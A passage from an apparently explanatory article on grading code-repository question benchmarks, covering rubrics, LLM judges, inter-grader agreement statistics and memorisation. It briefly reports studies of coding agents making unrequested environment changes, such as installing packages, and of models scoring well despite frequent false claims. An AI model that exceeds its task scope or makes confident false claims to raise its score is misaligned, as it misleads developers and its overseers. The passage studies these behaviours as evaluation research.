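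Later benchmarks have kept much of this design. SWE-QA-Pro uses five criteria with ten points each. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) averages the scores of three judge models from different companies, which should reduce the effect of any one model's biases. But if all three rate a wrong answer highly for clarity, the average will be high too. Zhang and colleagues dropped relevance and clarity for Code-QA-Bench, whose judge scores accuracy, completeness and specificity.

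Developers benefit from clear answers, so there is a case for measuring clarity. But adding the clarity score to the correctness score is a mistake, because a well-organised paragraph can then make up for a wrong number. Peng and colleagues publish the score for each dimension separately, so readers can ignore the total and look at correctness alone.

### RubberDuckBench's rubrics

Mohammed and colleagues put unusual effort into the 15 questions in RubberDuckBench, five each for Java, Python and C++. A language model picked out suitable reviewer comments from real pull requests and rephrased them as questions, and three of the researchers had to agree on each question.

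They then wrote a rubric for each question:

1. They studied the project, the pull request and the discussion, and built a small program that reproduces the relevant code.
2. They wrote test cases for this program that demonstrate the correct answer. These scripts come with the benchmark, so anyone can run them.
3. Three curators drafted rubrics individually and discussed them until they agreed.
4. They tried the rubric on a random sample of model responses and revised it when a response didn't fit, a method they borrowed from the marking of American Advanced Placement exams.

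The second step improves on checking a reference by reading, because a curator who has misunderstood the code will probably see a test fail. The fourth helps with correct answers that nobody anticipated. But a rubric took 12 person-hours on average, or about 180 hours for all 15 questions. At that rate, a benchmark of 500 questions would take 6,000 hours, roughly three years of work for one person.

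One C++ question comes from Mantid, a scientific data project. A class stores names in a map, a structure in which each value has a key. A reviewer asked why a colleague had started looking up values with `at()` instead of square brackets. If the key is missing, `at()` reports an error, while `[]` adds a new entry. Because `[]` can change the map, C++ also doesn't allow it inside a method marked `const`, which must not change the object. In this code the key is never missing and the lookup is in a `const` method, so only the `const` restriction matters.

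Each answer starts with seven points, and graders subtract from there:

| Criterion | Points | Deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a difference? | 2 | 1 if the answer doesn't say; 2 if it says there is none |
| Missing keys | 3 | 1 for not explaining how the two behave; 1 for not mentioning that keys are never missing here; 2 for suggesting that they could be |
| Use in a `const` method | 2 | 1 for not mentioning that the method is `const`; 1 for not explaining that `[]` isn't allowed there |

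The answer "Yes. If the key is missing, `at()` gives an error and `[]` adds an entry, so `at()` is safer here." is fine as a statement about C++ in general. It keeps both points for the first criterion and loses both for the third. For the second, it explains the behaviour correctly but loses 2 points for presenting missing keys as a real concern. It also doesn't mention that keys are never missing, which would cost another point if graders apply both deductions. The total is therefore 3 or 2 out of 7, so even a rubric that took 12 hours can leave a decision to the grader.

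The low score seems fair because the question is about this code, but the answer would have been the same for any C++ project.

### What a false claim should cost

RubberDuckBench deducts twice as much for a false statement as for leaving out the same point, because a false statement is more likely to mislead. An engineer who reads "I couldn't find the production value" knows that she has to keep looking, whereas an incorrect answer of "30 seconds" misleads her. But an omission can mislead her almost as much if the answer correctly says "The default is 30 seconds" and doesn't mention that production uses another value.

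The ratio between the two deductions determines when guessing pays. Suppose a model could add a statement that has probability p of being right. Leaving it out costs o points, and getting it wrong costs f points. The expected cost of including it is (1 − p)f, so including it pays when

p > 1 − o/f

RubberDuckBench usually deducts 1 point for an omission and 2 for a false statement, so a statement is worth including if it is more likely right than wrong. To discourage statements that are less than 90% certain, the deduction for a false statement would have to be ten times the deduction for an omission.

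When answers are scored by recall of facts, a missing fact and a wrong one lower the score equally, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. False statements about anything not on the list of facts don't lower the score. SWE-QA's scale may even favour guessing, because its descriptions of correctness mention omissions as well as errors, so leaving something out can lower the scores for both completeness and correctness.

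Under a two-to-one ratio, a model that makes many false claims can still score above average. OpenAI's o3 made false claims in 10 of its 15 answers but scored 64.9%, compared with an average of 60.2% for the 20 models. Three models that made false claims in only 7 answers scored lower than the leaders, mainly because they left things out. A team that cares most about avoiding false claims should look separately at how many answers contain them.

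### RepoProbe's ten-point checklist

To get grades that vary less between runs than a judge's general impression, Yang and colleagues gave each of RepoProbe's 500 questions a ten-point checklist. Nine points go to between one and four items on technical knowledge. The tenth is for clarity and organisation, and an answer can lose it for severe hallucinations (invented facts) as well as for poor structure. Some items are all or nothing, while others give partial credit, such as 4 points for a fully correct explanation, 2 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. The judge must write down its reason before picking one of the allowed scores.

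A clear answer with no correct technical content can therefore score at most 10%, whereas in SWE-QA relevance and clarity alone can account for up to 40% of the score.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each checklist from a question and its one accepted answer. It also acts as the judge, so Yang and colleagues left it out of the models they tested. Human experts then checked the candidate questions, including whether the checklist items were correct and didn't mix several facts. They discarded more than half of the questions, mostly because a model could answer them without understanding the repository.

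To test the method, Yang and colleagues had the judge grade three models' answers five times with the checklists and five times with SWE-QA's five-dimension prompt. The standard deviation measures how far the runs typically fell from their average:

| Model | Average, five dimensions | Standard deviation | Average, checklist | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.3% | 2.9 | 76.3% | 1.7 |
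| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.4% | 3.5 | 71.8% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% | 3.3 | 65.6% | 2.4 |

The checklist is better than the five dimensions at telling these three models apart. Its scores vary less, but not because it gives everything a similar score, since it puts 10.7 points between the first and last model, compared with 9.1 for the five dimensions. All three models scored about 14 points higher than on the full benchmark, so this experiment presumably used easier questions.

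### Steadier, but more accurate?

Repeating the grading reveals only random error, so it can't expose a wrong reference answer. The two methods' scores also differ by about 14 to 17 points on every model, and the experiment doesn't show which is closer to the grade an expert would give. Yang and colleagues report no comparison of checklist scores with human grades.

One of their examples suggests that scores were steadier with the checklist partly because it left out a disputed point. In answering a question about a project called Pulse, Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that the project fully supports a certain feature. With the five-dimension prompt, the judge treated this claim as a contradiction of the reference in one run and gave 50%, but in another run it praised the answer's accuracy and gave 90%. With the checklist, the judge found in all five runs that the answer left out the second of two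 solutions, and the example shows a score of 70%. That feedback is useful, but it doesn't settle whether the claim was false, which the checklist didn't cover.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors in a rubric's criteria from errors a judge makes in applying the right criteria. RepoProbe's five runs used the same checklists, so they could reveal only variation in the judging. A second checklist written by Claude from the same accepted answer might change the scores by more than 2 points.

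Gerek and colleagues measured variation from both sources. They grade patches, so they could also compare their scores with test results, using 7,291 patches from 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified. For tasks with both passing and failing patches, the rubric ranked a passing patch above a failing one about 83% of the time. This is good evidence that the scores track correctness to some extent, although they say it doesn't validate the size of any particular score. Explanations have no such tests, so the closest equivalent for RepoProbe would be to have experts grade a few hundred answers without seeing the checklists.

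### A correct answer outside the reference

A checklist based on one accepted answer may not give credit for a different solution. In one RepoProbe question, a Windows user of adk-python, a toolkit for building AI agents, asked whether the project could add a setting for where it saves its logs, because the program crashed while creating a symlink (a file that points to another file). Windows lets only some users create symlinks. GPT-5.2 explained how to add the setting. In this case, though, the answer deserved a low grade, because the program would still have tried to create a symlink in the new location and crashed.

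The maintainer's solution was to replace `os.symlink` with `shutil.copy2`, which copies the file instead of linking to it. Yang and colleagues show three checks for this question: whether the answer identifies the missing privilege as the cause, whether its solution deals with that cause, and whether it replaces the symlink with a copy.

Other solutions exist. Sun (2021), commenting on a Python bug report titled *Add a section to Windows FAQ explaining os.symlink*, notes that the privilege can be added to a user account or group. Python 3.8 and later can also create symlinks without it if Windows is in developer mode. An answer that recommended either solution would probably pass the first two checks and fail the third.

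Losing some credit might be reasonable here. Sun warns against relying on developer mode for regular scripts and applications, and copying the file works for every Windows user without any setup. But the third check would also reject a patch that catches the error and continues without the symlink, which might work just as well. This check has the same fault as the SWE-bench tests that require a particular function name. A better item would describe the outcome, for example that the program no longer crashes when it saves its logs.

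It helps to tell a model to include only criteria that any correct patch could meet, but this may not be enough. Gerek and colleagues gave their model this instruction, and among patches that passed the tests, those that resembled the developers' own still got higher scores.

### SWE-Atlas: every item must pass

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan et al., 2026) gives no partial credit. The benchmark includes 124 questions about codebases, with both questions and rubrics written by professional software engineers. Agents are expected to run the software as well as read it. Each question has 10.5 rubric items on average, and an answer must satisfy all of them to pass. Some items are negative, so an answer fails if it contains a particular error.

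The engineers had to supply a reference answer that passed their own rubric, and a separate team reviewed every task. Three more experts then checked the rubrics independently. Raghavendra and colleagues removed any item that at least two of the three considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. This should have removed many items like the one about copying the file.

Requiring an answer to satisfy every rubric item makes a pass meaningful, but it hides how close a failed answer came. One question asks why SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service, sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 set up a database, created two contacts with the same reply address, and showed messages going to the wrong person. It failed because it never tested a reply that matches no contact. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which only read the code and satisfied a third of the rubric, also failed. From the paper's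 summary of the question, it isn't obvious that an answer must cover unmatched replies, since those bounce instead of reaching the wrong user.

The strictness also depends on how the experts worded the items. For example, part of a question about Grafana, a monitoring tool, is whether the results of its alert checks ever appear out of order. The corresponding item requires that the answer "Reports whether evaluation results appear out of order", and gives timestamps in the right order as an example of evidence. An answer that wrongly says the results are out of order would still satisfy the literal wording. The example should steer the judge towards the right verdict, but none of the question's 11 items is a negative one that would catch the false report.

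Raghavendra and colleagues had their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, grade 30 answers to codebase questions five times. It gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of items. They also compared it with human graders on 200 items from all three of the benchmark's task types. Agreement was 0.88 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They chose Opus because GPT-5 reached only 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.78. Comparing the judge with people provides much better evidence than repeated runs alone.

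But small error rates add up when every item has to pass. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of satisfied items, and its mistakes are independent, about 10% of perfect answers will fail. At 2%, about 19% will. Wrongly accepting an unsatisfied item matters less, because an answer that misses several items passes only if the judge accepts all of them. Raghavendra and colleagues report agreement for single items, so it is unknown how often human graders would have reversed the verdict on a whole answer.

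## What agreement between graders shows, and what it does not

Benchmark builders often defend a grading method by having several graders label the same answers and reporting how often the labels match. Raghavendra and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.88 between their LLM judge and human graders on SWE Atlas. Agreement this high is good evidence that the labels don't depend much on who assigned them, but weaker evidence that they are correct, because graders who rely on the same wrong reference answer will repeat its mistakes.

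### Running a human grading study

Suppose a team wants human labels for 300 answers about a repository. A sound study would go roughly like this:

1. Recruit graders who know the programming language and can follow a call from one file to another.
2. Give them the repository at the commit the questions refer to. With only the reference answer, a grader can check whether two texts match but can't notice that the reference is wrong.
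3. Run a pilot on 20 or 30 extra answers, discuss the disagreements, and fix the written instructions.
4. Hide which system wrote each answer, and shuffle the answers.
5. Have each grader label the answers alone, before any discussion.
6. Calculate agreement from these independent labels.
7. Settle the disagreements, either by discussion or by asking another expert (adjudication), and keep the original labels alongside the final ones.

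Agreement has to come from before adjudication. Afterwards it is 100% by construction, however much the graders disagreed at first.

Preparing graders better probably increases their agreement a lot. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) studied ratings of short descriptions of what a function does. They first considered an existing set of 6,253 ratings by 226 developers, but the developers' agreement on whether a description had the right content was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So they recruited nine people with master's degrees in computing and gave them written guidelines for interpreting the five-point rating scale. Three people rated each of 1,163 descriptions. Agreement on content was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. Agreement on conciseness was below 0.6 for both, which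 makes sense because how short a description should be is partly a matter of taste. The whole improvement can't be attributed to the guidelines, because the raters and the descriptions were different too.

Graders who discuss hard cases in a pilot gain information that an LLM judge doesn't have, which makes it difficult to compare the two. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, avoided this by giving three human coders and 13 language models the same written instructions, with no discussion. As a result, their coders probably agreed less than a trained team would have. For a benchmark, it is better to run the pilot and add every decision made in it to the instructions, so that the judge receives them too.

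### Correcting for chance

Two graders who label answers at random will still agree on some of them. If one marks 60% of answers correct and the other 70%, they should agree by chance on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of answers. Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders got beyond that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is negative if the graders agree less often than chance would predict.

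Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more graders. It uses the overall share of each label across all graders, so different people can grade different answers as long as each answer gets the same number of labels.

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement. It allows for missing labels and lets researchers count a disagreement between "correct" and "partly correct" as smaller than one between "correct" and "incorrect".

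The intraclass correlation is used for numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between graders and random error.

The right choice depends on the design of the study. The table below mostly follows the recommendations of Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*:

| Design | Statistic |
|---|---|
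| The same two people label every answer correct or incorrect | Cohen's kappa |
| Each answer gets three labels, possibly from different people, and the labels have no order | Fleiss' kappa |
| The labels have an order, such as correct, partly correct, incorrect | Krippendorff's alpha, or a weighted Cohen's kappa if there are only two graders |
| Some labels are missing, or some answers have more graders than others | Krippendorff's alpha |
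| Graders give points, for example out of 100 | Intraclass correlation or Krippendorff's alpha |

Researchers often interpret the result with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which anything above about 0.6 is "substantial" agreement. Caban objects that the scale was made for behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation. Krippendorff recommends stricter thresholds of 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. No cut-off suits every purpose, because a benchmark that has to separate systems two points apart needs much better grading than one that compares a good system with a useless one.

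### 90% agreement, twice

In both of these invented samples, two graders label 100 answers and agree on 90 of them:

| | Balanced sample | Lopsided sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both say correct | 45 | 90 |
| Both say incorrect | 45 | 0 |
| Only grader A says correct | 5 | 5 |
| Only grader B says correct | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50² + 0.50² = 0.50 | 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 |
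| Kappa | (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80 | (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095 = −0.05 |

In the lopsided sample, each grader marks 95 answers as correct. Two graders who each chose those 95 at random would agree on 90.5 answers on average, slightly more than these two did.

This is the prevalence effect. When nearly every answer gets the same label, chance agreement is so high that a handful of disagreements brings kappa down to zero. The low value here reflects a real problem, although some researchers see the effect as a defect of kappa. Each grader rejected five answers, but they never rejected the same one. These labels therefore provide no evidence that either grader can catch wrong answers.

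They don't provide much evidence against it either, because they depend on ten answers. Kappa would be 0.16 if the two graders had rejected one answer in common, and 0.37 if they had rejected two. The best remedy is to include more wrong answers in the sample. Researchers should also publish the four counts, which show the problem more clearly than any single statistic.

This effect appears in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested LLM judges on the logs of coding agents. Three people labelled 200 runs, and their majority vote decided whether the agent had, for example, made unnecessary changes to its environment, such as installing packages nobody asked for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human majority on 98% of runs, Gemini 3 Flash on 92.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 74%, but all three had a kappa of −0.01.

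If the percentages and kappas come from the same 200 labels, they are consistent only if the human majority found exactly one violation and none of the three judges flagged it. In that case, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with the human majority on 99.5% of runs. Do and colleagues reasonably attribute the low kappas largely to the prevalence effect, but the 98% agreement is just as uninformative, because one violation is too few to show whether a judge is good at finding them. On another label, whether the agent had read the right files, Gemini's 96.5% agreement came with a kappa of 0.85, so that agreement is informative.

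Human graders can also agree on most labels and still have a low alpha. In one task that Nakamura and colleagues studied, the coders agreed on 90% of labels but alpha was 0.37. Fewer than 14% of the labels in that task were positive. In another task, the coders agreed on 88% of labels and alpha was 0.73.

### Three outside engineers and a judge

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues ran one of the better checks of an LLM judge on repository questions. They compared an agent that searches an index of the code with one that delegates exploration to a sub-agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and they checked whether people would have given the same verdicts.

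The graders were three software engineers from outside the research team, each with at least two years of professional experience. They graded 800 answers, 100 from each combination of four models and two search methods, without knowing which system had written them. For each answer, they independently chose pass, partial or fail and gave a score out of 100.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
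|---|---|---|
| The three engineers with each other | 88.5% | 0.81 (Fleiss) |
| The engineers' majority with the judge | 84.0% | 0.74 (Cohen) |
| The same, for answers from index search | 87.0% | 0.78 |
| The same, for answers from sub-agent search | 81.0% | 0.69 |

The judge's verdicts clearly track the engineers', and its scores differed from the engineers' average by a mean of 5.2 points. It agrees with the engineers slightly less than they agree with each other (0.74 against 0.81). The real gap is probably larger, because the judge was compared with the majority verdict of three engineers, which is steadier than any one engineer's verdict and so easier to match.

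The kappas may understate how closely the graders agreed. Pass, partial and fail have an order, but the researchers appear to have used unweighted kappas, which count a disagreement between pass and partial as heavily as one between pass and fail. By Caban's criteria, an unweighted kappa is the wrong statistic for this design. If most disagreements were between neighbouring verdicts, a weighted statistic would be higher.

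The lower agreement on sub-agent answers matters most for the study's conclusion. The difference could be noise, since the confidence intervals overlap (0.72 to 0.84 for index search and 0.63 to 0.75 for sub-agent search). The researchers suggest it arose because the sub-agent answers were longer and more complex. If the difference is real, the judge makes more errors on sub-agent answers, which can distort the comparison between the two systems.

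The judge passed 65.2% of the index search answers and 46.2% of the sub-agent answers. It disagreed with the engineers' majority on 19% of the sub-agent answers, and kappa doesn't show whether it was more lenient or stricter than they were. The disagreements would have to be extremely one-sided to produce the whole 19-point gap, so index search very likely did better. But the judge's errors could still have made the gap look a few points too big or too small. The engineers' own pass rates for the two methods would show how big it is.

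### Moving the pass mark

Even perfect agreement on the scores wouldn't show where the pass mark belongs. If one system scores 72 on every question and another scores 68, the first passes every question and the second passes none when the pass mark is 70, but both pass every question when it is 60.

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues recalculated their results with pass marks from 50 to 90 instead of just 70. Index search stayed ahead for all four models at every pass mark they tried, but the size of its lead changed a lot. These are the figures for two of the models:

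| Model | Lead in average score | Lead in pass rate at 70 | Range of leads for pass marks from 50 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.9 points | 49.6 points | 27.8 to 63.1 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7 points | 10.6 points | 7.4 to 19.6 points |

Index search led by at least 3.8 points for every model, so the order of the two methods is a solid result. The claim that "index search answers 50 points more questions correctly" is less informative, because the size of that gap depends mostly on the cutoff score for a correct answer. The researchers sensibly treat the comparison of scores as their main evidence. Index search also scored higher on correctness alone for every model, so clarity does not explain its lead.

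### A lenient grader and a near-perfect correlation

Mohammed and colleagues report much higher agreement for RubberDuckBench, the 15 questions with the carefully written rubrics. Three of the researchers graded every answer, and their intraclass correlation was .991. When the team tried LLM judges instead, the correlation was .709, with errors of over 20% in some cases, so they graded by hand. They don't specify whether the .709 compares the judges with each other or with people.

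The .991 needs some care. There are two families of intraclass correlation. Absolute agreement asks whether graders give the same scores, while consistency asks only whether their scores rise and fall together. Suppose two people grade five answers out of seven points:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 (43%) |
| Lenient grader | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 (71%) |

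The graders' consistency is a perfect 1, but their absolute agreement is 0.56. A reader who saw only the consistency figure would not know that the choice of grader changes the average score by 28 percentage points.

Mohammed and colleagues call their statistic "ICC3" and cite a 1979 classification by Shrout and Fleiss, in which the third form measures consistency. So the .991 probably doesn't rule out that one of the three graders was more generous than the others. A generous grader would hardly affect the ranking of the models, because all three people graded every answer and the generous one would raise every model's score. But it would affect the finding that the 20 models averaged about 60%. If a larger benchmark split the answers between graders, the ranking could also be affected, since some models could get the generous grader more often.

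The graders' familiarity with the rubrics probably also raised their agreement. Three of the paper's five authors wrote the rubrics and three graded the answers, so at least one person did both. The rubric for the C++ map question doesn't specify whether to apply both of two deductions for the same omission. People who discussed that case while writing the rubric will apply it the same way, but an outsider has only the text. The agreement of .991 shows that this team could apply its own rubrics consistently. Other researchers who download the benchmark should expect lower agreement, and three outside engineers like those in the index-search study could measure how much lower.

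### As good as another human?

If people disagree with each other, it seems unfair to expect an LLM judge to agree with them perfectly. A common test is whether the judge agrees with a person as often as another person does. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, applied it to SWE-Judge, a tool that prompts a model in several different ways and averages the resulting scores. For each dataset, the tool picks the combination of prompts that best matches human scores on ten examples. These are the average Cohen's kappas:

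| Dataset | What people graded | Two people | SWE-Judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa | Short Python snippets | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Card2Code | Python code for game cards | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| APR-Assess | Patches that fix bugs | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Summary-Assess | Descriptions of Java code | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that SWE-Judge can reliably replace human graders for code generation and program repair. The repair result is decent evidence for that. The CoNaLa result is much weaker evidence, because matching a pair of human graders with a kappa of 0.26 is a very low standard. The match could mean that the judge is as good as a competent developer, or that the developers' labels are too noisy to tell. Cohen's kappa also treats a one-point difference on CoNaLa's 0-to-4 scale as complete disagreement, which probably makes the human labels look less reliable than they are.

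None of these tasks involves questions about a repository. Summary-Assess is the closest, since its graders have to judge an explanation, and the judge did worst on it. But its ratings by 226 developers come from the dataset that Crupi and colleagues rejected for low agreement. Their own raters agreed far more on the same kind of task, so 0.16 shouldn't be treated as the limit of human agreement. Researchers who want to show that a judge is as good as a human first need human raters who agree with each other.

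### How often benchmark papers report agreement

Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, published between 2022 and 2026, and counted 26 (47%) that report no chance-corrected agreement statistic. The number seems to be 31, because his breakdown lists another five papers that give only raw agreement. In his judgment, 11 of the 55 use a suitable statistic and explain why.

These numbers don't show how common the problem is across the field. Caban picked the papers to illustrate different failures, and five of them include no grading of their own. SWE-bench is among the 26, but its tests produce the same verdict whoever runs them, so it needs evidence that the tests are right rather than a comparison between graders.

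Caban also had three language models classify the same 55 papers. He and the models reached an alpha of 0.83 on which statistic each paper reports, but only 0.54 on whether that statistic suited the study. He therefore puts more weight on his count of which statistics the papers report than on his broader estimate that about 80% of the papers misuse or omit agreement statistics. The models had to quote the passage behind each classification, and 8–10% of their quotes weren't in the paper.

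### Can validity be multiplied?

Caban proposes a formula for combining the weaknesses of an evaluation:

V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V, the validity of the whole evaluation, is the product of three values. V₁ measures how well the tasks represent the intended ability, V₂ how well simulated users match real ones, and V₃ the quality of the grading, for which Caban uses an agreement coefficient. If these are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, V is 0.42, so an evaluation with three moderate weaknesses would be less than half valid. Caban states that this is a heuristic, not a theorem.

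The formula is a useful reminder that good grading can't make up for unrepresentative tasks, but it doesn't hold up well as a calculation. Suppose half of all answers are correct and two graders each label 90% of them correctly, with independent mistakes. Both are right on 81% of answers and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% and kappa is 0.64. With perfect tasks and no simulated users, the formula would cap validity at 0.64, but the correlation between either grader's labels and the truth is 0.80. In classical test theory, the limit is the square root of reliability, which here is 0.80. A majority vote of three such graders would be right 97.2% of the time.

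The formula can also give a result that is far too high. If graders all follow the same wrong reference, their kappa is 1, so V₃ wouldn't lower the result at all.

The inputs are another weak point. For SWE-bench, Caban sets V₁ at 0.59 because stronger tests changed 41% of the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified. Small changes in score can move many entries on a crowded leaderboard, so the 41% doesn't measure how much of the benchmark's information was lost to bad tests. For comparison, Wang and colleagues estimated that about 11% of passing patches were wrong. Caban leaves V₃ blank for every benchmark he examines and rightly doesn't calculate any totals, since reporting the evidence on tasks and grading separately is more informative than multiplying such different quantities.

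### Everyone agrees and everyone is wrong

Suppose the benchmark wrongly stores "30 seconds" as the production timeout in the earlier example. Three graders who rely on this reference could have a kappa of 1, and a fourth who opened production.env and graded correctly would lower the agreement.

The same caution applies to the 800 answers in the index-search study. If the engineers relied on SWE-QA's reference answers, as the judge did, a wrong reference would have misled them all without lowering their agreement.

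Repeated runs of a test can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Crupi and colleagues checked the tests in CoderEval, a set of function-writing problems, by submitting functions that do nothing useful. A function with an empty body passed for nine of the 230 Java problems, and one that only returned a fixed value, such as zero or null, passed for another 17. Rerunning those tests would give the same wrong verdict every time. Benchmark builders can check an LLM judge the same way, for example by testing whether it accepts a fluent answer that describes the wrong class.

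Agreement between two graders sets a minimum for their average error rate. If each answer has one right label, at least one grader is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. On that assumption, pairs of engineers in the index-search study, who disagreed on 11.5% of verdicts, were wrong at least 5.75% of the time on average. But agreement doesn't set a maximum, because both graders can give the same wrong label, and the labels alone don't show when this happens.

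Finding those cases requires evidence from outside the group of graders. A team could have a new expert answer 30 of the questions from the code alone and compare the expert's answers with the stored references. It could also mix in answers it has already shown to be right or wrong by running the program, and count how many the graders mark correctly.

### Why two graders disagree

A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that somebody made a mistake. Here are three ways in which two people could disagree about the answer "30 seconds":

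| Cause | What happened | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The question is about production, and one grader didn't open production.env | Showing that grader the file |
| Ambiguous question | The question doesn't name an environment, and the graders assumed different ones | Rewriting the question |
| Different standards | Both know the production value is 10. One gives partial credit for correctly describing client.py, and the other gives none | Deciding what the score is for, and writing it into the rubric |

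Agreement statistics count disagreements the same way whatever their cause. To tell the causes apart, graders need to record a short reason with each label, such as "wrong, production.env sets 10" or "partly right, the tracing is good."

Nakamura and colleagues argue that ambiguity explains much of the disagreement about how to classify texts in political science. They had people and language models classify texts in 14 tasks, for example by whether a passage is about fiscal policy. In the seven tasks with better human agreement, models matched a human annotator on about 89% of texts when the other two annotators agreed, but only 66% when they disagreed. In one task, clearer instructions raised agreement between people from about 0.27 to 0.64, which is good evidence that vague instructions caused many of the disagreements in that task. Two of the smaller models did worse with the clearer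 instructions, perhaps because the instructions were also longer.

The argument applies only partly to code. Graders can disagree on a question because it is hard, even if it has a definite answer. When the answer depends on six files, some people will miss one, and a language model may well miss the same one. The disagreements would then concentrate on the same questions, as they do with ambiguous texts. With code, someone can often settle the answer by tracing the call or running the program, which shows that the question wasn't ambiguous.

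### From several labels to one score

The simplest way to combine three labels is a majority vote. If each grader is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Voting doesn't help when most graders overlook the same thing, as OpenAI's reviewers apparently did with SWE-bench's narrow tests. It can also replace a correct label with a wrong one, when two graders who didn't open the right file outvote the one who did.

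Adjudication handles that case better, since the grader who found the file can show it to the others. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues did something similar when they classified the causes of failed runs. Two of them labelled 400 failures independently, with a kappa of 0.78 for the cause, then settled their differences by going back to the full logs. They report both the kappa and how they reached consensus, so readers can see how much disagreement they had to resolve. Adjudication adds cost, though, and graders may give in to a senior colleague. Adjudicators also usually review only disputed answers, so they won't discover a mistake that every grader made. Reviewing a random sample of undisputed answers as well would help catch such mistakes.

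The third option is to keep all the labels and publish their distribution. This is a good way to handle different standards, because developers differ on how much credit a half-right explanation deserves and a single label hides that disagreement. It is poorly suited to errors, since a benchmark shouldn't record a production timeout of 30 seconds as one-third correct because one grader in three thinks it is the answer.

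In practice a team can combine these methods. It can adjudicate first to remove errors, rewrite or drop the ambiguous questions, and keep the spread for whatever is left. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range for such leftovers, calculated by counting every disputed case first as a no and then as a yes. For two systems that each answered 100 questions, it could look like this:

| System | Agreed correct | Agreed incorrect | Disputed | Possible score |
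|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 25 | 15 | 60% to 75% |
| B | 66 | 28 | 6 | 66% to 72% |

Either system could be ahead, depending on how strictly graders mark the disputed answers. A majority vote would produce a winner but hide this uncertainty. The range of possible scores still depends on the agreed labels being correct, so a wrong reference answer could put a system's true score outside it.

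## Whether a correct answer shows that the repository was read

Even when the reference answer is right and the graders apply it accurately, a correct answer doesn't show that the agent got it from the repository. Most of these benchmarks use popular open-source projects, and the training data of large models almost certainly includes their code, documentation and discussions. An agent may therefore be able to answer correctly without opening a file. How much this matters depends on what the score is used for.

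### Three ways to be right without looking

Django gives every database field with a fixed list of choices a method that returns the readable name of the current choice. A user complained that Django was overwriting their own version of this method. A model without access to the repository might still name the file to fix, `django/db/models/fields/__init__.py`, for any of these reasons:

- **Recall of the item:** it saw this issue and its fix in training.
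- **Recall of the project:** it never saw the issue, but it knows where Django keeps its code for fields.
- **A good guess:** it remembers neither, but "models" and "fields" are natural folder names in a project like this.

Recalling the item doesn't help a model with any other issue. Recalling the Django project helps with other questions about Django but not with a company's private code. Guessing from conventions works in most well-organised projects, and human developers do it all the time.

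In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the text of an issue and the name of the project, and asked which file needed changing. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside SWE-bench. The 53% suggests that guessing and general knowledge are often enough to find the file, although some of the outside projects, such as NumPy and pandas, are famous too. The 23-point gap suggests that models also draw on information specific to SWE-bench's projects or issues. Testing models on newer issues from the same projects can help separate knowledge of the projects from memory of the issues, because a model can't have memorised an issue written after it was trained.

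Remembering a fix isn't always enough to pass. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes models that had memorised a patch but put it in the wrong place because they misjudged where the bug was.

### Taking the repository away

Code-QA-Bench, whose questions an agent derived from answers it had already found in the code, runs every question under three conditions:

| Condition | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
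| Closed-book | Only the question |
| Code-only | The code, without comments, documentation files or docstrings (explanatory text inside functions and classes) |
| Documented | The full repository |

Zhang and colleagues treat the difference between code-only and closed-book scores as the contribution of reading code, and the difference between documented and code-only scores as the value of documentation. These are the averages for four models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

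| Questions | Closed-book | Code-only | Documented | Gain from code | Gain from documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 528 answerable from code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 | 0.357 | 0.007 |
| 100 that depend on documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.231 | 0.071 |

The paper's headline gain of 0.23 from code access is for the 100 documentation questions. The gain on the main set is 0.36, so the headline figure understates how much code access helps on the benchmark.

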